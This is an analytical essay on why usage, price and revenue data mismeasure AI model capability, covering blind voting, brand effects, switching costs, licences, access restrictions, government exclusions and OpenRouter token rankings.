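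Hiding models' names on LMArena removes the effect of brand but not of style. Voters liked a positive tone and strongly disliked tentative answers, so a model that correctly expressed doubt could lose to one that was confidently wrong. High scores on coding benchmarks were associated with greater utility for maths and programming but lower utility for writing and casual conversation. Style also matters outside LMArena. Caoui reports that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after launching the more capable GPT-5 because many users preferred the older model's manner.

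Blind votes are also limited as a check on Nagle and Yue because most of the hidden quality a business might pay for, such as reliability over a job lasting hours, cannot show up in a short chat. And because LMArena's users pay nothing, their votes don't measure how much they value a better answer. Caoui's estimates could still help to measure brand among consumers. One could use them to predict what share of chatbot users each developer would have if nobody saw the names. The difference between the predicted and real shares would be a rough measure of brand, habit and distribution together.

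### Changing only the label

A more direct test of brand would be to show people identical answers under different names. The closest experiments use AI models as judges, so they provide little evidence about human customers, but they show how a label could affect judgments.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) varied what models were told about their own identity. Including each model's true name in its instructions raised GPT's preference for itself by 6.3 standard deviations and Gemini's by 1.4. Telling GPT that it was not ChatGPT had no comparable effect, so the name's presence alone does not explain the result.

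A visible difference in quality can outweigh even a strong brand preference. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) had AI models recommend consumer products from real and invented brands. When the real brand had worse specifications, the models chose it in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials. Brand determined their choice only when the products looked the same. If human buyers of AI behave similarly, brand should matter most when benchmark scores are nearly equal, which is also when market data would be most useful as a tiebreaker.

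Familiarity and preference can also differ. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) first asked models to name a brand in a category and later asked them to pick one. The brand a model named first made up 89% of its answers to the opening question but 31% of its final picks. For coffee, the most common answer changed from Starbucks to Stumptown. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, however, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

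These experiments have some direct relevance to AI markets because software now makes some of the choices between models. A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examined requests for which a cheaper model would have done equally well. Random errors in a router's quality estimates produced no bias, so it chose the expensive model about half the time. Errors that systematically favoured expensive models did produce a bias, but shuffling the models' identities removed it. In trained routers, most of the bias came from each model's average score, not from anything in the request. A router can thus keep choosing an expensive model for its general reputation on tasks where that reputation is irrelevant.

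### Models under false names

OpenRouter sometimes offers a new model without naming its developer. It first did so on April 3, 2025, with a model called Quasar Alpha. According to OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025), the model was free, but OpenRouter and the developer would record every request and answer. A second anonymous model, Optimus Alpha, followed. On April 14, OpenRouter announced in *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) that both were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

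Anonymous models can attract users quickly. Quasar Alpha entered the top ten in five of OpenRouter's categories, although it was generally considered solid but not state of the art, according to the blog post *Quasar Alpha* by Kilo Code, which makes a coding tool. In February 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 appeared anonymously as Pony Alpha and processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to the blog post *GLM-5*. In August, Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, stressed that nobody knew whose servers Ox Alpha ran on and that its provider kept every prompt.

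These launches show that a model can spread on OpenRouter without a famous name. They also suggest that many of OpenRouter's customers don't insist on a vendor they trust, at least for work that isn't confidential. But the launches are weak evidence of capability, mainly because the models were free, and free trials can inflate usage, as MiniMax's did.

The anonymous models' developers were also easy to guess. Kilo Code's post describes technical clues that pointed to OpenAI, and Pony Alpha sometimes identified itself as GLM. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that testers soon linked the model to Z.ai, partly through how it split text into tokens. People made a game of guessing the developer, and this probably accounted for some of the early traffic.

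A model's price usually changes when its real name is revealed, so comparing usage before and after doesn't isolate the value of the name. When OpenRouter revealed Optimus Alpha's identity, it closed the free version and listed GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. It did not redirect requests to the paid model, so customers had to choose to switch to it. That makes the later usage more informative about what the model was worth to them, but it still doesn't separate the effect of the name from that of the price. A developer could separate them by charging the normal price during the anonymous trial, or by keeping the model free for a few weeks after revealing its name.

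### The cost of leaving

Even a customer who knows that another model is better may not switch, because switching has costs. For example, a customer who changes providers in the middle of a conversation loses the discount for stored text.

*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending identical conversations to a DeepSeek model that had already stored them and to a Qwen model that had not. Sending the conversation to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as continuing with DeepSeek at 10,000 tokens, and 25 times as much at 100,000 tokens. When neither provider had stored the text, however, Qwen cost 44% to 47% less than DeepSeek.

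A customer could therefore be right to stay with the more expensive model for the rest of a long task. But the customer pays this switching cost only once, since the new provider also stores the text after processing it, and a new conversation doesn't incur it at all. So it can explain why a customer stays with a model for an afternoon, but not for several months.

Other obstacles to switching last longer. Developers adjust their instructions to how one model behaves, build tools around it and test the whole system. In Eastwood's article, Nagle describes companies that have built "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, and says switching may save them money in the long run but will be expensive at first. Such a company's continued use of a model shows only that no rival is better by enough to repay the expense of switching, so a somewhat better model may exist.

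*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that switching costs exist but can be overcome. It points out that the four leading American companies' closed models had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, as use of Chinese models grew. But it also reports that the American models' total usage was still rising. The lower share therefore doesn't prove that many people switched, because existing customers may have stayed while new work went elsewhere.

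### Defaults, bundles and contracts

Many people use whichever model their app selects. In the blog post *AI's functional capability is created by marketing*, ianv claims that almost nobody changes the default and that most people rely on impressions and on what others say. This is an opinion without usage data behind it, but default settings clearly direct a lot of traffic. An app's product team may have picked the default after careful testing, or because it negotiated a discount.

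Subscriptions can also influence what people use a model for. According to ianv, subscribers could spend only half of their Claude allowance on Anthropic's Claude Fable, so many had Fable plan their work and used other models to carry it out. Planning takes fewer tokens than doing the work, so token counts would make Fable look like a minor model even if it did the part that required the most capability.

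Some users replace a product's default model. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, yet OpenRouter's page for GLM-5.3-Flash lists it as the public app that sends the model the most traffic, at 5.74 trillion tokens. The people using it this way deliberately connected it to a competitor's much cheaper model. They are probably more knowledgeable and price-sensitive than the typical Claude Code customer, who would not appear in OpenRouter's data.

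Large companies may choose a model based on which cloud provider they already use. During the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's models through their cloud services, while Microsoft's Azure sold OpenAI's. A bank that already kept its data on Azure could add an OpenAI model to an existing contract, but it had to deal with another supplier to use Anthropic's. The bank might therefore have used OpenAI's models more because Microsoft sold them than because of their capability.

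Azure began selling Anthropic's models after the study ended. If many established Azure customers then moved work to Claude, their earlier choices had partly reflected availability. If few did, most either preferred OpenAI's models or found switching too much trouble. Customers who joined Azure after the change would help distinguish these two explanations, because they had no existing system to convert.

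### Firms that use several models

Customers who use several competing products are said to be multihoming. A firm that already pays for two models has overcome some of the obstacles to switching and has probably compared the models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure's business customers using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025.

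In June 2025, most firms using several models still put more than 90% of their usage on one, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were experimenting rather than assigning different tasks to different models.

The figures are a poor guide to competition between developers. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so a firm could count as using two models when both were OpenAI's, such as GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. A firm moving from an old model to its successor would also count as using two that month. But a firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would appear to use only one.

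Concentrated use also means that token totals reflect fewer separate decisions than they seem to. Suppose a company sends 95% of its million monthly requests to one model. Those 950,000 requests may reflect a single decision that one engineer made last year. Treating each one as independent evidence of the model's quality would make an estimate of that quality look far more precise than it is. It would be better to count firms, or only the occasions when a firm reconsidered its choice.

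Firms that try a second model and then return to the first may be the most informative. If the second model was cheaper and easy to connect, their return suggests that it did the work worse. To use this evidence, researchers would need to know what each firm tested and why it went back, and monthly token totals don't show either.

### Which corrections work

The most common statistical correction for brand is to give each developer its own baseline in a regression, which economists call a creator fixed effect. The baseline accounts for whatever is the same across a developer's models, including its reputation and sales force, so the regression compares models from the same developer.

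Demirer and colleagues found an 87% discount for open-weight models after correcting for developers' reputations, compared with about 89% before the correction. The corrected estimate depends on developers that sell both open-weight and closed models, and its margin of error is wide, from roughly 67% to 94%. Still, it suggests that reputation explains little of the discount. Competition between hosts is a more likely cause.

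Giving each developer a separate baseline removes the capability gap between developers along with the effect of brand, so the regression can't measure that gap. Suppose customers value developer A's older and newer models at 3 and 4 units, and developer B's at 1 and 2. The regression shows that each developer's newer model is one unit better than its older one. The baselines absorb the two-unit difference between A and B, whether it came from A's famous name or from better models. They also can't remove the effect of one model's own reputation, such as that of a flagship with a celebrated launch.

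Comparisons between one developer's models have the same limit, but they can show how strongly customers respond to capability. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that scores 10 points higher on the index at the same price, and the demand model estimates a quality gain of 0.5 units. Suppose the developer also leads a rival by 10 points on the index and by 1.3 units in the demand model. If customers respond to capability the same way for every developer, the measured lead accounts for 0.5 of the 1.3 units. The other 0.8 is a mixture of brand, habit, distribution and capability the index doesn't measure.

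A blind test could help divide up the remainder if it used the customers' own work and lasted as long as the real job. A software company could have two models fix the same hundred bugs, hide which model wrote each fix, and record how many its engineers accepted and how many later failed. Counting failures would limit the influence of style, because a well-presented fix that breaks the program would still count against the model. If the leader's advantage was no larger than its benchmark scores predicted, the company would have little reason to think hidden capability explained its loyalty.

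## How do licences, access limits and law distort the data?

Licences determine who may run and sell a model, while developers' access rules and government orders determine who may buy it. Any of these can change a model's usage, price or revenue overnight without any change to the model. They also limit blind tests, because a company can test only the models it can use.

In the simple demand model, the quality gap between two models depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. If the data capture only part of each model's use, the calculated gap between A and B is therefore wrong by

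error = ln(fraction of A's use in the data ÷ fraction of B's use in the data)

If the data include all of A's use but only half of B's, they overstate A's lead by 0.69. If they include only a tenth of B's, the error is 2.30, which is larger than most gaps one would hope to measure.

### How an open licence changes the price

Nagle and Yue point out that anyone can host an open-weight model, so its customers pay for little more than computing. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies selling access to models in late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year, and most of them hosted open-weight models. A closed model's developer faces no rival seller of the same model.

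Suppose a closed model costs $0.20 per million tokens to run and its developer charges $1.50. If the developer then publishes the weights, competition between hosts might cut the price to $0.25, even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone who inferred capability from price would conclude that the model had become much worse. Measured usage could rise because the lower price attracts customers, or fall because some of the largest customers start running the model themselves and disappear from the data.

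Some open-weight licences restrict commercial use. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba chose for its Qwen3 models, gives similar freedom. Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, also permits commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for permission. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with an added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Cohere, a Canadian developer, published the weights of its Command R+ model in 2024 for non-commercial use only.

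Kimi K2's condition should hardly affect its price, since hosts can still compete. Meta's condition applies to only a few companies, but they are among the largest potential users, so Llama 4 could have less usage than an equally good model under the MIT licence. Cohere's restriction matters most because independent hosts can't sell Command R+ without Cohere's agreement, so Cohere can price it like a closed model even though anyone can download it for research. A study that sorts models into "open" and "closed" by whether their weights are public would group Command R+ with R1, although their prices are set differently.

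### Use that nobody counts

Nagle and Yue consider it nearly impossible to measure all use of open models, because people can run them on their own machines. Their study also leaves out fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. If a bank fine-tunes a Qwen model on its own documents and runs it in its own data centre, that use adds nothing to Qwen's recorded tokens or revenue. Yet the bank has probably examined the model more carefully than most customers who do appear in the data.

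Data from paid channels omit the use of open models on private machines. Closed models have no such private use, so the omission makes their lead look larger. Suppose closed models process 80% of tokens on all paid channels, as they did on OpenRouter in Nagle and Yue's data, and half of all open-model use takes place on private machines. Then there are 40 open tokens for every 80 closed ones, not 20. The closed models' real share is 67%, and the natural logarithm of the closed-to-open ratio falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

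Download counts are a poor measure of this hidden use because Hugging Face counts requests for certain files in a model's folder, usually a small configuration file, rather than people. A software team whose automated tests fetch a model 50 times a day adds about 1,500 downloads a month. A hosting company may download the same model once and then serve it to a million customers.

Each published fine-tuned or compressed version of a model gets its own page and download count, so a popular model's downloads can be spread over hundreds of pages. Adding the counts together can overstate the number of users, because one person may try a dozen versions before choosing one.

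Closed models have no downloads, so download counts can't measure the gap between a closed leader and an open follower. Among open models, the counts are skewed towards small ones that run on a laptop. The number of companies that pay to keep a model running may be a better guide, because each must set aside expensive chips for it. That number also depends on whether the licence allows companies to sell access.

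### One seller and a limited supply

Closed models are often sold at the same price through several channels. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, gives a single price for Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's API and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues therefore had to use open-weight models to measure responses to price.

A fixed price also makes shortages harder to see. If customers want more of a closed model than the developer has chips to supply, and the price doesn't rise, the developer has to ration it another way, such as by limiting requests per minute. Suppose two models cost the same and customers want 100 units of each, but the leader's developer can supply only 60. If the customers it can't serve use the follower instead, the data show 60 units against 140, and the demand model puts the leader 0.85 behind. New chips could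 remove that apparent gap the following month without any change to either model.

Regional limits have similar effects. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API requests from China and other places where it doesn't offer its services. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its services, wherever they operate. A Chinese firm that uses DeepSeek or Qwen may therefore never have been able to use GPT or Claude, so its choice is little evidence of which model is better. Worldwide totals mix such firms with customers who could pick any model.

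Conditions of use can drive away customers who have access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the safeguards too broad and that the data policy had "real costs for us with customers". In usage data, a hospital that rejected Fable because of the data policy would look the same as one that found the model inadequate.

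### Claude Mythos Preview: a leap that usage data missed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

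Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this was one of the main reasons for restricting access. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

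Two hundred organisations can use a model heavily and still give it only a very small market share. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free credits for Mythos Preview, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At Zhu's ratio of three input tokens to one output token, the average price is $50 per million, so the full credits would buy about 2 trillion tokens before any discount for stored text. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash processed nearly seven times as many on OpenRouter in its last free week. The public couldn't use Mythos Preview, and the demand model can't handle a market share of zero because it uses the logarithm of the share.

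Tests nevertheless showed a large jump in capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, into a capability index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

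The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Benchmarks did not immediately show the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and some people thought the two models were equally good. According to Epoch AI, this was because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were nearly saturated. The difference became clear only after evaluators tested the version that Anthropic's partners had and researchers released harder benchmarks.

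The evidence for a jump in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, is much weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws in public records from 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

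Even detailed records of how customers used Mythos Preview left its advantage at this task uncertain. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget.

Mythos Preview's list price was perhaps the only market sign that the model was unusual. Its input price was two and a half times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's o1-pro had cost six times as much as Mythos Preview, and few people who saw the price could try the model to judge whether it was worth it.

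Usage data could not have shown public use of a model of this class before June 9, two months after the announcement, when Anthropic released the successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled them for every customer. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It later lifted the whole order, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that access would start to return on July 1. Fable 5 was one of the world's most capable models, but the order kept its usage at zero for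 almost three weeks.

A sudden withdrawal can still reveal customers' second choices. If most Fable users had moved to a GPT model rather than an older Claude, that would suggest they valued capability more than Anthropic's brand or their existing setup. But Fable had been available for only three days, so many users probably went back to the model they had used the week before.

### When governments exclude a model

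A government can also exclude a developer from part of the market for much longer. Suppose that two equally capable models cost the same and each has half the market. A government then bars a fifth of all customers from using model A. If A's customers in that group move to B, A's share falls to 40% and B's rises to 60%. A researcher using the demand model would infer a quality gap of 0.41 in B's favour. The shares remain equal among customers who may still use either model, so a researcher who could identify those customers would avoid the error by using only their choices.

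The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is a real example. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

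In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, so the exclusion remained in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that day that the court would probably agree to the rehearing.

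People outside the department are also affected, because the law lets an agency bar its contractors from subcontracting the agency's work to the supplier. A contractor might have to stop using Claude on military projects and find it simpler to use one rival model throughout the company. Its civilian work would then count towards the rival's share too.

The court was concerned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from performing some tasks government users requested, and that the department couldn't be sure the model would work as needed. It didn't find that Claude lacked ability. The restrictions made the product worse for this customer, but a model that refuses a task may still be capable of it, so the loss of military customers is evidence about Anthropic's terms, not about a capability gap.

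Bans on Chinese models can have a different effect, because they often target the developer's own app or online service. Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek's service in January 2025, and Australia ordered DeepSeek's products off federal government devices in February. Since the weights are public, a private company that can't or won't send data to China can often use the same model through an American or European host. DeepSeek's own API then loses tokens and revenue, while OpenRouter still counts the tokens under DeepSeek's name. A ban on the model itself, whoever hosts it, would reduce both DeepSeek's API usage and OpenRouter's count.

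The threat of a ban alone may reduce usage. Nagle and Yue mention aversion to foreign models as one possible reason customers pass over cheap open ones. A firm that expects a ban has good reason to avoid building its software around a Chinese model, however capable the model.

### The same sales, counted in two ways

Developers count revenue in different ways, so it may be no more reliable than token counts. In late September 2026, Mills's *Scoop* (2026), written for the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put it at $50 billion. Companies often calculate annualised revenue by multiplying one month's sales by twelve, but the lower figure did not reflect a sudden collapse in OpenAI's sales.

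The difference came from sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

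Applying OpenAI's method to Anthropic makes less difference. A source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) estimated that it would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. Figures in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report, are consistent with this estimate. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the sales made through them, which provided half of its revenue last year, so the partners' cut is about 8% of the total.

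A 16% cut for partners can't explain OpenAI's missing $20 billion, because even if the whole $70 billion had come through partners, they would have to keep 29% of it. Either partners keep much more than 16%, or OpenAI doesn't count some partner sales at all, as Reuters reports is the case for sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

| Annualised revenue | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
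|---|---|---|
| With partner sales at full value | $65 billion | Nearly $70 billion |
| Without the partners' cut | About $60 billion | Almost $50 billion |

OpenAI leads in the first row and Anthropic in the second. Because the figures are two months apart and Anthropic was growing quickly, they don't show which company was ahead in September. The first row is better for inferring what customers value because it is closer to what they paid. How a developer and a cloud company divide that money is irrelevant to which model is more capable.

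### Which way each measure is biased

The direction of the error depends on who leads. The table assumes the most common comparison, between a closed leader and an open-weight follower.

| Measure | Source of the error | Effect on the leader's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Private use of the follower is missing | Too large |
| Token counts | The leader's developer restricts access or runs short of chips | Too small, or invisible |
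| Token counts | A government excludes one of the models | Too small if it excludes the leader, too large if it excludes the follower |
| List prices | Rival hosts push the follower's price towards the cost of computing | Too large |
| Spending | The follower is cheap to buy, and its private use is missing | Too large |
| Reported revenue | The leader counts partner sales in full and the follower doesn't | Too large; too small if the methods are the other way round |
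| Downloads | The leader has none, while tests and repeat downloads inflate the follower's count | No valid comparison |

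## When usage and benchmarks disagree, which is right?

For most of 2026, Chinese models have led in tokens processed on OpenRouter, while American models have led on most capability tests. Chinese models processed more tokens than American models for 30 weeks in a row up to November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Both results can be correct, because the Chinese lead comes mainly from small, cheap models that process huge amounts of text. That lead is weak evidence about who has the most capable model.

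### Two rankings with no model in common

In the week to December 7, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and together they processed 125 trillion tokens. The other three were from the United States and processed 22 trillion. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 77.8 trillion, more than the other nine combined. DoNews reported that it scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was not among the ten most used, although Artificial Analysis had scored it at 65 in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026).

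Yicai Global's country totals for the week to November 22, 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, seem to cover only the nine most used models. They therefore leave out about 80 trillion of that week's 210 trillion tokens. Chinese models still had a majority, because 111 trillion is 53% of 210 trillion.

The lead was slightly less certain in September. In the week of September 7 to 13, the most popular Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens and the most popular American models 21.8 trillion, out of 127 trillion on the whole platform, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). American models could have led overall only by processing at least about 90% of the remaining 44 trillion tokens, which is unlikely. The run of 30 weeks is well documented for the most popular models and probably holds for the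 platform as a whole.

A bigger problem is that usage rankings and capability rankings cover different models. In mid-September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* listed the ten models with the most tokens and, separately, the models with the highest scores on Artificial Analysis's index. No model was in the top ten of both lists. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.4 and 52.8, near the top of the index. The most used models were mostly small, cheap versions with names like "Flash", and the leader that week was an American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A customer who picks DeepSeek's Flash over Luna is choosing between two inexpensive models, and that choice is not evidence about Fable or Astra.

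Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max tied with Fable 5.1 at 53.4 on the index, but the tie is poor evidence that Chinese models had closed the gap with American ones. A second entry for the same model, labelled 0902, scored only 45.4, and Yicai Global reported two days later, also citing OpenRouter, that no Chinese developer was in the top five.

### Why the token counts are so high

Low prices are the main reason. Yicai Global reports that about 90% of the tokens DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed in September were cache reads, meaning text the host had stored from an earlier request. Customers paid about 0.6 cents per million tokens for the model, roughly 80% less than for similar models such as GLM-5.3-Flash.

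AI agents produce many cache reads because they resend the whole conversation at every step. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of the next 19 steps sends 580,000 input tokens in total. Only 48,000 of those are new, so 92% are repeats. Dataconomy reports that agents also generate more than half of all output tokens on OpenRouter.

If 90% of the 65 trillion tokens that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed in the week to November 22 were also cache reads, customers paid about $350,000 for those cache reads. Claude Opus 5 has a list price of around $5 per million tokens of new input, so the same money would buy 70 billion tokens, about 1/800 as many. Agents that use Claude also repeat input, so repetition alone can't explain why DeepSeek is ahead, but customers have little reason to limit repetition when it costs almost nothing.

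Chinese developers seem to make a gross profit despite their low prices. A UBS survey cited by Yicai Global put most of their gross profit margins between 20% and 40%. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, points out that DeepSeek led in October even though it had raised the prices of its flagship models significantly in August. An analyst quoted in the article takes this as an endorsement of the models' capability and stability as well as their value for money. But DeepSeek's most used model was still one of the cheapest, which weakens the argument.

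Free access has inflated the counts of individual models, but it doesn't explain Chinese models' lead over American ones. In OpenRouter's ranking for a week in late October, two of the top ten entries were labelled free: MiniMax M3.1 Flash, with 12.6 trillion tokens, and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American company Nvidia, with 5.5 trillion. Chinese models led American ones by 98.7 trillion tokens to 22.7 trillion, or 4.3 to 1. Without the two free entries, the ratio rises to 5.0 to 1.

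This test misses some free use. Apps can pay for a model and offer it free to their users, as the coding tool Cline did with an earlier MiniMax model, according to Dataconomy. Anonymous previews are another gap. In the thirty days before OpenRouter's late October ranking, a model under the alias Space Bunny Alpha processed 46.9 trillion tokens, the third-highest total on the platform. The alias does not show which country the model came from.

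A few heavy applications could account for much of the rest. In mid-September, the open-source AI agent Hermes Agent processed 1.61 trillion tokens, twice as many as Claude Code. That was more than a third of the total for the ten largest apps on OpenRouter's list, which covers only apps that agree to tracking. If the developers of an app this large change its default model, they can move more tokens than thousands of individual customers.

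Sudden swings in usage also suggest that a few large users account for much of it. According to OpenRouter, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 lost 28% of its tokens in the week to December 7. That fall of about 30 trillion was more than all three American models in the top ten processed that week. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65%. The models are unlikely to have become that much worse in a week. It is more likely that large users finished a job or switched defaults, or that a promotion ended, although the totals can't show which.

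Automatic routing probably matters less. OpenRouter's choice between hosts moves tokens among companies that run the same model, so it doesn't affect that model's total. A developer that redirects its old access point to a new version changes which of its own models leads. Neither practice can put Chinese models as a group ahead of American ones. Programs that choose between different developers' models could do so, but the public totals don't show their traffic separately.

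In a report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes American companies' adoption of Chinese models to cost, customization and "near-frontier performance". The committee recommends building an American alternative, so it had a reason to stress how competitive the Chinese models are, but its explanation is consistent with the usage data.

### The same market in dollars, requests and customers

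Rankings by spending look very different from rankings by tokens. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimated each developer's share of both for the four weeks ending in mid-April, just before the Chinese run began. It calculated spending by multiplying each developer's tokens by an average price, so the dollar figures are estimates.

| Developer | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Average price per million tokens |
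|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% | $1.12 |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% | $1.47 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | 4.6% | $0.77 |
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% | about $8 |

(Anthropic's price is derived from the other figures in the table.) The four developers' models processed almost equal numbers of tokens, but spending on Anthropic's models was ten times spending on Alibaba's. The same month, Codesota's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* examined 30 applications on OpenRouter and found a different leader for each measure. Claude Opus 4.6 received the most money, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro processed the most tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus was used in the most applications, 27 of the 30.

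The pattern also appears at Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps and runs a similar gateway to models from many developers. In May 2026, DeepSeek's share of tokens there rose from under 1% to 17%, while its share of spending stayed near 1%, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Those shares imply that customers paid, on average, about a twentieth as much per token for DeepSeek's models as for all others. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August, open-weight models had 56% of the gateway's tokens and 14% of estimated spending. Closed models therefore cost nearly eight times as much per token, on average.

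Most of OpenRouter's growth in 2026 was also in cheap tokens. Between early January and mid-November, paid tokens rose 44-fold but spending rose only 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). On November 30, users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, but the following week none of Google's models were among the ten most used by tokens. The spending lead is based on a single day's figures and may not last.

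Counting requests instead of tokens narrows the Chinese lead, because a long request counts no more than a short one. In the week beginning October 19, five Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent) received 45.7% of requests on OpenRouter, while OpenAI and Anthropic together received 24.0%. The ratio is less than two to one, and including Google and other American developers would lower it further. Among the ten most used models at about that time, the ratio by tokens was more than four to one.

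Counting customers may remove the lead. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* include the share of teams that used each model between mid-August and mid-November. A model named Jev was first, with 19.0%. Claude models took four of the next five places, with between 9.6% and 15.8% of teams each, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna took the other. The share of teams is closer to a count of separate decisions than any token total is, though a team that tried a model once counts as much as one that used it every day. Vercel's customers may also differ from OpenRouter's.

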